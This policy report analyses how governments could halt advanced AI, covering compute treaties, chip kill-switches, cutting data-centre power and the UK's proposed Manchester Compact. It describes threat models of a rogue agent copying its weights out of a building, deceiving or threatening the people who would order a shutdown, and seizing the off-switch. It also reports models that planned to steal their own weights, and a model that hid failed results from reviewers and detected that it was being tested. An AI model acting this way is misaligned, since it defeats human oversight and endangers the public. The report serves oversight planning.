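If only one country restrained its companies, its rivals could overtake it, so several proposals would put these tools under a treaty. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, have drafted one in full. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than were used to train some leading models of 2025, until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely. The group expects this could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

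An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it day to day. Within 120 days, every member country would have to gather any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the banned level of training, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

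Inspectors at the declared sites could install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to power the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Once chips support remote deactivation, the draft would also let the Council use it to disable hardware whose use nobody could verify.

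A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can prevent it. But the Council acts by consensus and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could apparently also block the deactivation of its own chips. Requiring both countries to sign the chips' licences would remove this weakness, because the chips would stop if either refused. But it would also let each country shut down the other's AI industry, which neither is likely to accept soon.

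Countries would first respond to a breach with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft cites past interventions against weapons programmes as parallels. Gathering the chips in known places would make such action easier, and would also let every government know where its rivals' most valuable targets are.

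*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a looser system that starts with the United States. The government would ask companies to pause training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would encourage other countries to do the same. Within about a year, it would require large clusters (equivalent to roughly 1,000 H100s) to get regular permission from a remote "governor". An international agency would later receive the same usage reports and agree on limits with the member states, which would enforce them through national law.

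Under Aguirre's plan, inspection would consist mainly of automatic reports of how much computing each cluster had done, without access to the models or data. The main sanction for a user would be losing permission to run, and export controls would keep advanced chips from countries that stayed out. The plan is far less intrusive than MIRI's but relies more on the chips. Aguirre thinks current hardware could support a first version, which is more optimistic than the grades Barnett and colleagues give.

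Aguirre would also cap how fast an AI system may run, at 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. This is useful because a limit on training doesn't restrict how fast a finished model runs. But inspectors would have to decide whether cooperating agents, like those in OpenAI's July test, count as one system.

### Checking a rival's data centres

Neither plan would last unless the United States and China could check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training would mostly be ones that nuclear inspectors have already solved. The main preparations include starting early with an incomplete system that is easy to improve.

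Nuclear verification offers substantial precedents. Washington and Moscow allowed hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START I treaty, despite deep distrust. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 cameras around the world. But Ansari mentions two important limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation that a border guard could detect, and AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

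Military data centres would be the hardest sites to open to inspectors. MIRI's draft agreement would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities. This might make the agreement acceptable, but the sites most likely to house a secret project would receive the least scrutiny.

The MIRI draft allows people to keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. METR's finding in November about AI-assisted progress at Anthropic suggests that this may no longer be true. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor what models are used for, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult that would be.

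### How governments could lose the capacity

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Four are reversible. For example, companies might gain too much political influence or states might refuse inspections, but a change of mind could undo either. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places no government tracks and the growth of chip-making in more countries.

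The remaining five are almost impossible to reverse. Researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient training method or a new approach to AI. The other three are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing its weights, and releasing a system that can copy itself and survive without human help.

Creating such a model is on the list even if its developer never releases it, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training routinely produces many copies on different machines, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a cheap portable drive. A country that really had deleted its model could not convince a suspicious rival. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that would substantially help to build a more harmful successor, so the best models of late 2026 may already be close to meeting it.

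Barnett does not claim to know when any of these losses will become final, and so recommends that governments act early by tracing existing chips, keeping chip-making concentrated, funding research on monitoring, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and exchanging information with rivals. None of these steps would halt AI development, and most would also be useful for milder regulation.

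Barnett recommends limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing from large cloud companies instead. That would make chips easier to find, but it would also leave universities and small firms dependent on companies that may compete with them.

The timetable for new hardware is also tight. Ansari cites an estimate that controls inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If the work had begun in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. The concentration of chip-making that would let governments insist on such controls would have eroded by about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions, or by about 2036 on the optimistic ones.

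### Old chips and better algorithms

Chips already in use have no security blocks, and their owners could refuse any software update that added a licence check. But Petrie cites a finding that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued, today's chips would provide less than 4% of the total after four years.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that 4% of a huge total could still be enough to train or run a dangerous model. They would find the old chips through sales records, power use and interviews with the technicians who install them. Clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, but those below 100 may be very hard. This objection therefore means a chip treaty would take more work, but it doesn't rule one out, at least while dangerous models need large clusters.

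Better algorithms are a greater threat, because they reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Barnett reports estimates that the computing required for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would take about 200 years to train on the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Training would take two years if better algorithms cut the requirement a hundredfold, which would happen in a little over four years at the slow rate and in about 13 months at the fast rate.

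Developers could also spread training over many small clusters. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but they show that training need not happen in a single building that inspectors could visit.

Scher and colleagues would respond by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. To check compliance, they propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The ban is the hardest part of their plan to enforce, because an algorithm can be a few lines on a whiteboard. But the plan depends on it, since chip controls alone would work for some years at best. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly predicts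 that many risky capabilities will come within reach of hardware that nobody governs.

### Stolen keys and shared keys

An attacker could issue unlimited licences by stealing the authoriser's secret key, or permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of it. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and including blocks that use different kinds of cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock everything.

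Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them. The block would survive any advance in code-breaking, but each licence uses up part of the secret, so Petrie assumes monthly renewal. This makes it among the slowest blocks to halt a chip.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks could stay so small once engineers added protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But Ansari also argues that security need not be perfect, as long as companies find cheating more expensive than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical and would leave traces for inspectors to find. The greater danger from states is a flaw secretly added to every chip at the factory.

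This reasoning applies better to people who cheat than to a superintelligent system, which might find a flaw that works on every chip at once or deceive the people who sign the licences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could take over the off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems. The signing equipment would need at least as much protection from AI as the chips.

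Whoever held the key would also have great power over everyone else. A government able to switch off chips abroad could put whole countries under the kind of pressure Anthropic faced over Fable 5. Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable however good the technology was, and points out that the IAEA has no power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

The usual answer is to divide the key among several governments. If *N* of *M* governments must sign each licence, a thief needs *N* keys, and it takes

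*M* − *N* + 1

refusals to cause a halt. Suppose there are five governments. If all five must sign, the system is very hard to rob, but any one of them can switch off everybody's chips. If three must sign, a thief needs three keys and a halt needs three refusals. Raising *N* protects against theft and makes abuse of the halt easier, so the governments could not have the best of both. Three of five seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary renewals, but Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority.

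Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative concentrates power further, because a handful of people at one company might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a serious point if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. The keyholders would still need limits, such as published reasons for each refusal and separate keys for hospitals and other essential services.

### States that stay outside

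Both treaty plans would deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join, while members could keep buying and using them under supervision. The threat works only while members make nearly all the chips, and it gives outsiders a reason to build their own industry. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up a rival's innovation. MIRI's draft partly allows for this by controlling chip-making equipment more tightly than the chips, because a factory can supply a country for many years.

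Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few holdouts. Force might work against a small country with one large data centre, but using it against a nuclear power could start the kind of war the treaty was supposed to make less likely. An agreement without the United States or China would therefore have little chance of working.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would still have some value. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause might last a couple of years before anyone else did. Both countries belong to the G20, where Britain hopes to reach its agreement. Until licensed chips exist, however, inspectors would have to do most of the checking in person.

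## Cutting electricity to a data centre

People who hear that an AI system might become dangerous often reply that someone could simply unplug it, because every AI chip needs electricity. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a local cutoff trivial, also told Hall that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American officials could do if the companies involved did not unplug a rogue AI system themselves. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. It covers the sites where frontier models run, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites where developers train them.

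### Six steps, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step.

| Step | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer; the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer; cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
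| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges; the owner of the building | Officials must reach many private parties, one missed connection is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
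| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility; grid operator; government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

A data centre operator can switch off one customer's machines, but a utility can usually cut power only to the whole building. In a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' computers, a grid cut-off would stop all of them, perhaps including a hospital's records system.

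If each of the first five of the six steps had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail in only one in 100,000 emergencies. But a capable system could make several fail together by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by taking over the computers that would carry it out. Colgan and colleagues therefore think a hostile system would try to make all five fail, so nobody should treat that outcome as a freak accident.

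### An agent on rented machines

In their main example, a developer licenses a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence lets the developer restrict what the firm builds and sells, but the developer has no control over the agent or the hardware, so it cannot shut the agent down.

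Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the people defending against it. Nobody has a complete list of its credentials, so revoking the known ones does not lock it out.

Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware because a power cut would be most useful in that case. Officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation, and nobody would cut a building's power over a minor incident.

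A weakness of the example is that the firm, once convinced that its agent was out of control, could ask the data centre to switch off its machines without involving an official. The case for a compulsory power cut therefore depends on why the firm or the data centre might refuse.

One reason is the revenue they would lose. Another is that they might not take the danger seriously. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident. Companies don't always ignore danger, since OpenAI shut down its own agents in July 2026. But that was an internal test, and the firm in the example would have to stop a product it sells.

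### Who may order the cut

If the firm and the data centre both refuse, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route and the grid is "at best a weak backstop". According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility, or for an event that starts by itself inside a computing facility and endangers people thousands of miles away.

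Utilities disconnect customers who fail to pay, and grid operators order rolling blackouts when supply runs short. These powers exist to collect debts and protect the grid. A utility that cut power to stop a customer's software could expect a lawsuit, so it would have good reason to wait for a court order.

The federal government also has emergency powers over electricity. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump had the Department of Energy use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to keep ageing coal plants from closing. An administration willing to stretch these powers to keep a power plant open might also stretch them to turn off a data centre. Officials might therefore act even if they could not do so quickly "within the law". But a utility might hesitate to obey a legally doubtful order, and even a short legal dispute could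 give the agent time to spread.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This criticism partly applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, since its orders would go to AI companies and it provides no way to cut the power if they fail to comply.

### Backup power

Backup power is the simplest of the five ways Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown order could fail. When a data centre loses its grid supply, batteries usually take over at once and carry the load until generators start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. These systems are meant for blackouts, but they would respond the same way if a government ordered the utility to cut the supply.

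Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centres, has had several outages that illustrate the problem:

- In July 2024 a transmission line failed and about 1.5 gigawatts of demand dropped off the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, treats this as the precedent for the larger event two years later.
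- In the summer of 2025 a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County. The data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environment department.
- On 22 July 2026 data centres drawing 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that this was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026) attributes it to a power line fault in Ashburn, after which the operators briefly ran their backup generators.

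To stop the computers, officials would also have to disable the batteries and generators, or at least block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out. If a site had 48 hours of fuel, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example of a slow halt would take about 173 million more actions after the utility cut the power. Small installations are no easier to stop, because a server with eight H100 chips draws roughly ten kilowatts, which a portable generator can supply.

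Someone therefore has to enter the building or persuade a person inside to help. The operator's own switches can then cut power faster and more precisely than the utility's.

A sudden cut can also endanger the grid. Power stations have to match demand constantly, so when several gigawatts of demand vanish within seconds, voltage and frequency rise, and other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals on large computing loads. PJM had been considering "ride-through" rules, which would keep data centres connected during brief disturbances. Such rules have the opposite purpose to an off-switch, but regulators could use the same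 process to require large data centres to be able to reduce their demand in stages when ordered to stop.

### Copies elsewhere

Anyone who wants to cut the power must first find the machines running the AI. An agent's visible activity may pass through accounts and servers far from the chips that run its model. Cloud companies and colocation operators may not know what their customers are running.

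Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The time this takes may be short. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, copying a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The copy would still need suitable chips at the other end, and many agents cannot reach their own weights. But an agent that could copy the weights would have 13 minutes many times over while a court considered an order, and could continue on backup power afterwards. Responders should therefore normally cut the network before the power.

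A power cut works best when all copies of the system are in known buildings, nothing can leave over the network, and someone on site can switch off the backup supply. If a copy is already running elsewhere, cutting the power cannot end the emergency, but it may still be worth doing. Shutting down a site that runs 1,000 copies would greatly reduce what the system could do that day, even if one copy survived on a small server. A superintelligent system would probably have copied itself before anyone suspected it, so the power cut would mostly give people more time to respond.

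American law is little help if the hardware is abroad. A US court could probably order an American company to switch off its foreign servers. But if a foreign firm owned the servers, US officials would need the host government to find the building, choose a legal power and use it. That government might refuse if it disputed the evidence or valued the system.

Some governments have begun to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025. Chinese companies could follow a domestic guide in an emergency, but the guide would not oblige China to act on an American request.

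### If the system has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered three options the United States could carry out quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. None looked reliable, and two would do enormous damage.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar shielding. The attack might therefore leave many of the AI's computers working while wrecking the electricity grid that people depend on.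 Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread or coordinate its copies, but would not destroy any of them. One target would be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine headquartered in the United States and three in allied countries. Even if all twelve stopped, many lookups would still work for about a day from saved records, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

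Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private links. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety services and industrial equipment, and the people trying to remove the AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI. One kind of program would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needed. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. Tight human control might make a hunter lose to an unrestricted opponent, but loosening that control might create a second emergency. The hunter's main advantage would be that people could give it whole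 data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could.

Where responders can identify specific targets, Vermeer prefers measures such as cutting power to a data centre cluster or a region. Vermeer also recommends planning with other countries before a crisis, because there would be no time to start negotiating during one.

### What a standard could require beforehand

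*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It proposes that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers would write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would track computing resources and consider making companies report incidents.

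Rehearsals should include the people who would give the orders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. A similar drill for a data centre could involve its operator, the utility, a judge and the developer, and continue until a real machine had stopped.

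Companies can act on their own servers faster than any such group can. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A standard could require large developers to have such procedures, but it would still need to include a manual procedure for leased machines and for cases in which the automatic one fails.

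Colgan and colleagues present their work as a diagnosis, not a proposal, but the failures they describe suggest some further requirements for large data centres. Each site could have a contact who answers at any hour and has authority to act, with a deputy in case that person is unreachable or compromised. The contact details and the means of confirming an order should also exist on paper, since the AI system might control the computers that store them.

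Each site could also keep an isolation plan that lists every network connection, battery and generator, and the order in which to disconnect them. The plan should identify the customers whose work affects people's safety and where that work would move. This would let the operator isolate one customer's machines without blacking out the building, and would let a court order specific steps.

The operator could then test how long isolation takes, one hall at a time to limit disruption. It could report separate times for cutting the network and stopping the machines. Those times should start when the order arrives and end only when the backup supply is off. If a site needs 40 minutes to close its last outside connection, and a model's weights could be copied out in 13, the operator needs a faster way to cut the network, however quickly the utility can cut the power.

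## The Manchester Compact and the standards promised for the G20

A British rule requiring isolation plans like these would cover only data centres in Britain, and most frontier models run abroad. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he would seek a wider agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", through the G20 (19 countries, the European Union and the African Union). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will agree the compact at their summit that November. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

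### What Burnham proposed

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays away from people who would misuse it.

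None of the four mentions halting a system. "Step in" could mean shutting a model down, correcting one answer or suspending one customer. The phrase describes an ability, so a company with a working off-switch that it never used could say it complied. It also doesn't specify whether a user, the developer or a government would step in, or how sure they would have to be that something was wrong.

A stricter reading is possible, because Burnham also wants countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". If people were about to lose control of a system, halting it might be the only way to keep to that principle. But this duty to halt is an inference, and a government could fairly object that it had never agreed to one.

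Three days earlier, attackers had struck the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. In the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham said that staff followed a well-rehearsed plan and took services offline to protect personal data, while regular benefit payments continued. This is close to what engineers call a safe state. But the department could stop only its own services, not the attackers' tools, much as Hugging Face could close only its own network in July.

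*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was published 12 days before Burnham's announcement and was more explicit about halting. It identifies ten gaps in British rules, one of them headed "Power to stop". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the prime minister had picked up many of the report's principles. The announcement matches the report most closely on reporting and checking, and least closely on stopping.

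| Gap identified by the committee | Closest wording in Burnham's guardrails |
|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers are "quick to report incidents" |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts "can check" |
| Power to stop | People can "step in" |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | AI stays "out of the hands of bad actors" |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | None |

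The last row may matter most for superintelligent AI, since its developer will use it internally first.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham's warning drew on a letter dated 29 November from the AI Security Institute, a British government research organisation that tests frontier models. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement, but they thought that prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months".

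Their main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They were firmer about present methods, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives figures on Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of AI in their own research. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic's increase took six months, and the summit where Burnham hopes to agree the compact is almost a year away.

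De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote in the letter that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. This is a problem for the guardrail about control, because nobody can yet guarantee that AI "does what we want". Until somebody can, the guardrail depends on people noticing trouble and stepping in.

Noticing is hard too, even with AI to help. Faisal reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, or 51% when it could also see the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). If a reviewer misses each violation with probability 0.51, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all of five violations is

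0.51⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3%

Such a reviewer would probably catch an agent that kept breaking the rules, but would miss a single decisive act, such as an agent copying its own weights, about half the time. Astra also suspected that people were examining it in 85% of runs, so good results from the independent checks that Burnham wants would be less reassuring.

### The standards due before Miami

The Prime Minister's Office promised that the institute would publish "details on new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. As of 5 December the institute does not appear to have published them, so nobody outside government can yet say whether the standards include a halting provision.

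Burnham has asked AI companies to work with the institute on the standards, and has offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations of their models. The words "for discussion" suggest a draft that other governments could change. Calling the drafts international standards is a little premature, since other countries would first have to adopt what the British institute proposes. Adoption can take years, as with ISO and IEC's unfinished guidance on human oversight.

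ISO and IEC documents already describe how to make an AI system controllable. The institute would therefore add most by specifying who may order a halt, on what evidence and how quickly, and who must confirm that the system has stopped.

### The September dispute over a kill switch

The government had turned down a more definite measure that autumn. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the Hugging Face break-in. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, 2026).

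Ten days later, Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The title is part of a remark that ends "created in the US", so the reason was apparently that Britain would still be vulnerable to American systems even if it switched off every system on its own territory.

This is a sound argument against relying on a British switch, but a weaker argument against having one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and foreign companies can run their models in British data centres, where a British order would have force. A switch might still drive some of those companies away, which would be a real loss, but ministers could weigh that against the benefit of a power reserved for rare emergencies.

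The rejection was also less final than it sounded. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The day before, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham planned to present Britain as an honest broker of a global agreement.

Burnham's November position is consistent with the September one on where to act, since an international agreement is the natural response if the most dangerous systems are American. It is less consistent on what to do. The government had argued that a switch in one country was not enough, so it might have proposed one for many countries, but the published guardrails don't. Britain is also asking other governments to ensure that people can step in, although it has not yet settled which of its own officials could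 do so.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China. Neither country has publicly committed to a halting rule.

The American position looked hostile at the start of the autumn. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* reported on 1 September that Washington would press other members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The article points out that a country with most of the leading developers gains less from international oversight than a country with none. Countries that neither build models nor regulate them well would gain the most from international standards but have the least power to insist on them.

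The United States has been more willing to deal directly with China. After a summit in September, it announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

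The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Without a text, neither government can show the other what it agreed to, and officials who did not attend the talks have nothing to implement.

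China's phrase is close to Burnham's principle, so the two governments should find it easier to agree on wording. But a government could keep a dangerous system running and still call it "under human control" because its officials were giving the orders. Bessent's version is narrower, since it covers only military decisions, and a person can take part in a decision without being able to stop the system.

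The incident channel may prove the most useful of these steps for an emergency halt. If an American agent were running on servers in China, or a Chinese agent on servers in the United States, officials would at least know whom to ask for help.

### From a G20 text to a rule

The G20 works by consensus, so one determined member can keep a sentence out of the final text. It has no court or inspectors, and its leaders sign only political promises. For a promise about human intervention to affect a company, engineers would first have to turn it into testable requirements, probably through a body such as ISO. Each government would then have to write those requirements into law, or at least into its own contracts with AI companies, and give some authority the power to enforce them.

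Banking standards have become law this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, a committee of bank supervisors wrote the Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold. The standards had no legal force, but G20 leaders endorsed them in November 2010, and an EU law implementing them took effect in January 2014. At the same pace, a compact agreed in November 2027 would become European law in January 2031.

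Standards for AI would probably be harder to put into practice than the banking standards were. Countries already had bank supervisors with legal powers and long experience of inspecting banks, and the new standards gave them stricter numbers to apply. Few countries have an authority with the legal power to halt an AI system, so most would have to create one as well as adopt the rule.

Even a strongly worded compact could not compel a member to pass the law, or force a company to stop a model or open a data centre to foreign inspectors. It also would not bind countries outside the group. A treaty could create such duties for the states that joined it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, has called for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The Cabinet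 Office replied by pointing to the AI Security Institute and its work with industry.

The US government may be more willing to accept the compact because its demands are modest. None of the four guardrails requires a new international body, because national institutes like Britain's could do the checking. But that also means no international authority could order a halt.

If the G20 fails to reach consensus, Britain could gather whichever countries are willing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico story, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. A coalition could agree on stronger wording than the whole G20, but without the United States and China it would leave out the governments with direct authority over most frontier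 developers.

### Principles first or binding rules now

Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense because developers work in many countries at once, and if each country defines an incident or a halt differently, a company may receive conflicting orders during an emergency. Shared definitions would make national laws compatible. A country that legislates first may also have to rewrite its law later, or may annoy the governments it needs to persuade.

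In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie recalls that Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie concedes that the argument for regulation in 2024 depended largely on what AI might do one day, since the best systems could barely search the web by themselves. Anthropic's Mythos has since found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and Ritchie thinks it is now time to regulate.

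In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also asked for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties in proportion to the risk. The government's response, on 20 November, stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, and it has set no timetable for a bill. But a regulator for banks or medicines has no obvious authority over a training run. Guardrails for growth also lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap, so the institute's evaluations depend on companies' cooperation.

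The argument for waiting is strongest for rules that only work if other countries adopt them, such as a limit on training, which a developer could avoid by moving the work abroad. It is much weaker for rules about what happens in Britain. Without American or Chinese consent, Parliament could require developers operating there to report incidents, give the institute a legal right to examine their models, and name an official who may order a British data centre to isolate a customer's machines.

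Ministers could start from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill also provides ways to add further requirements, though Burnham accepts that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. A duty to keep a tested isolation plan would fit with the bill's other duties and give British negotiators a working example to show the rest of the G20 before November 2027.

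## Whether halting rules are too weak or too costly to specify

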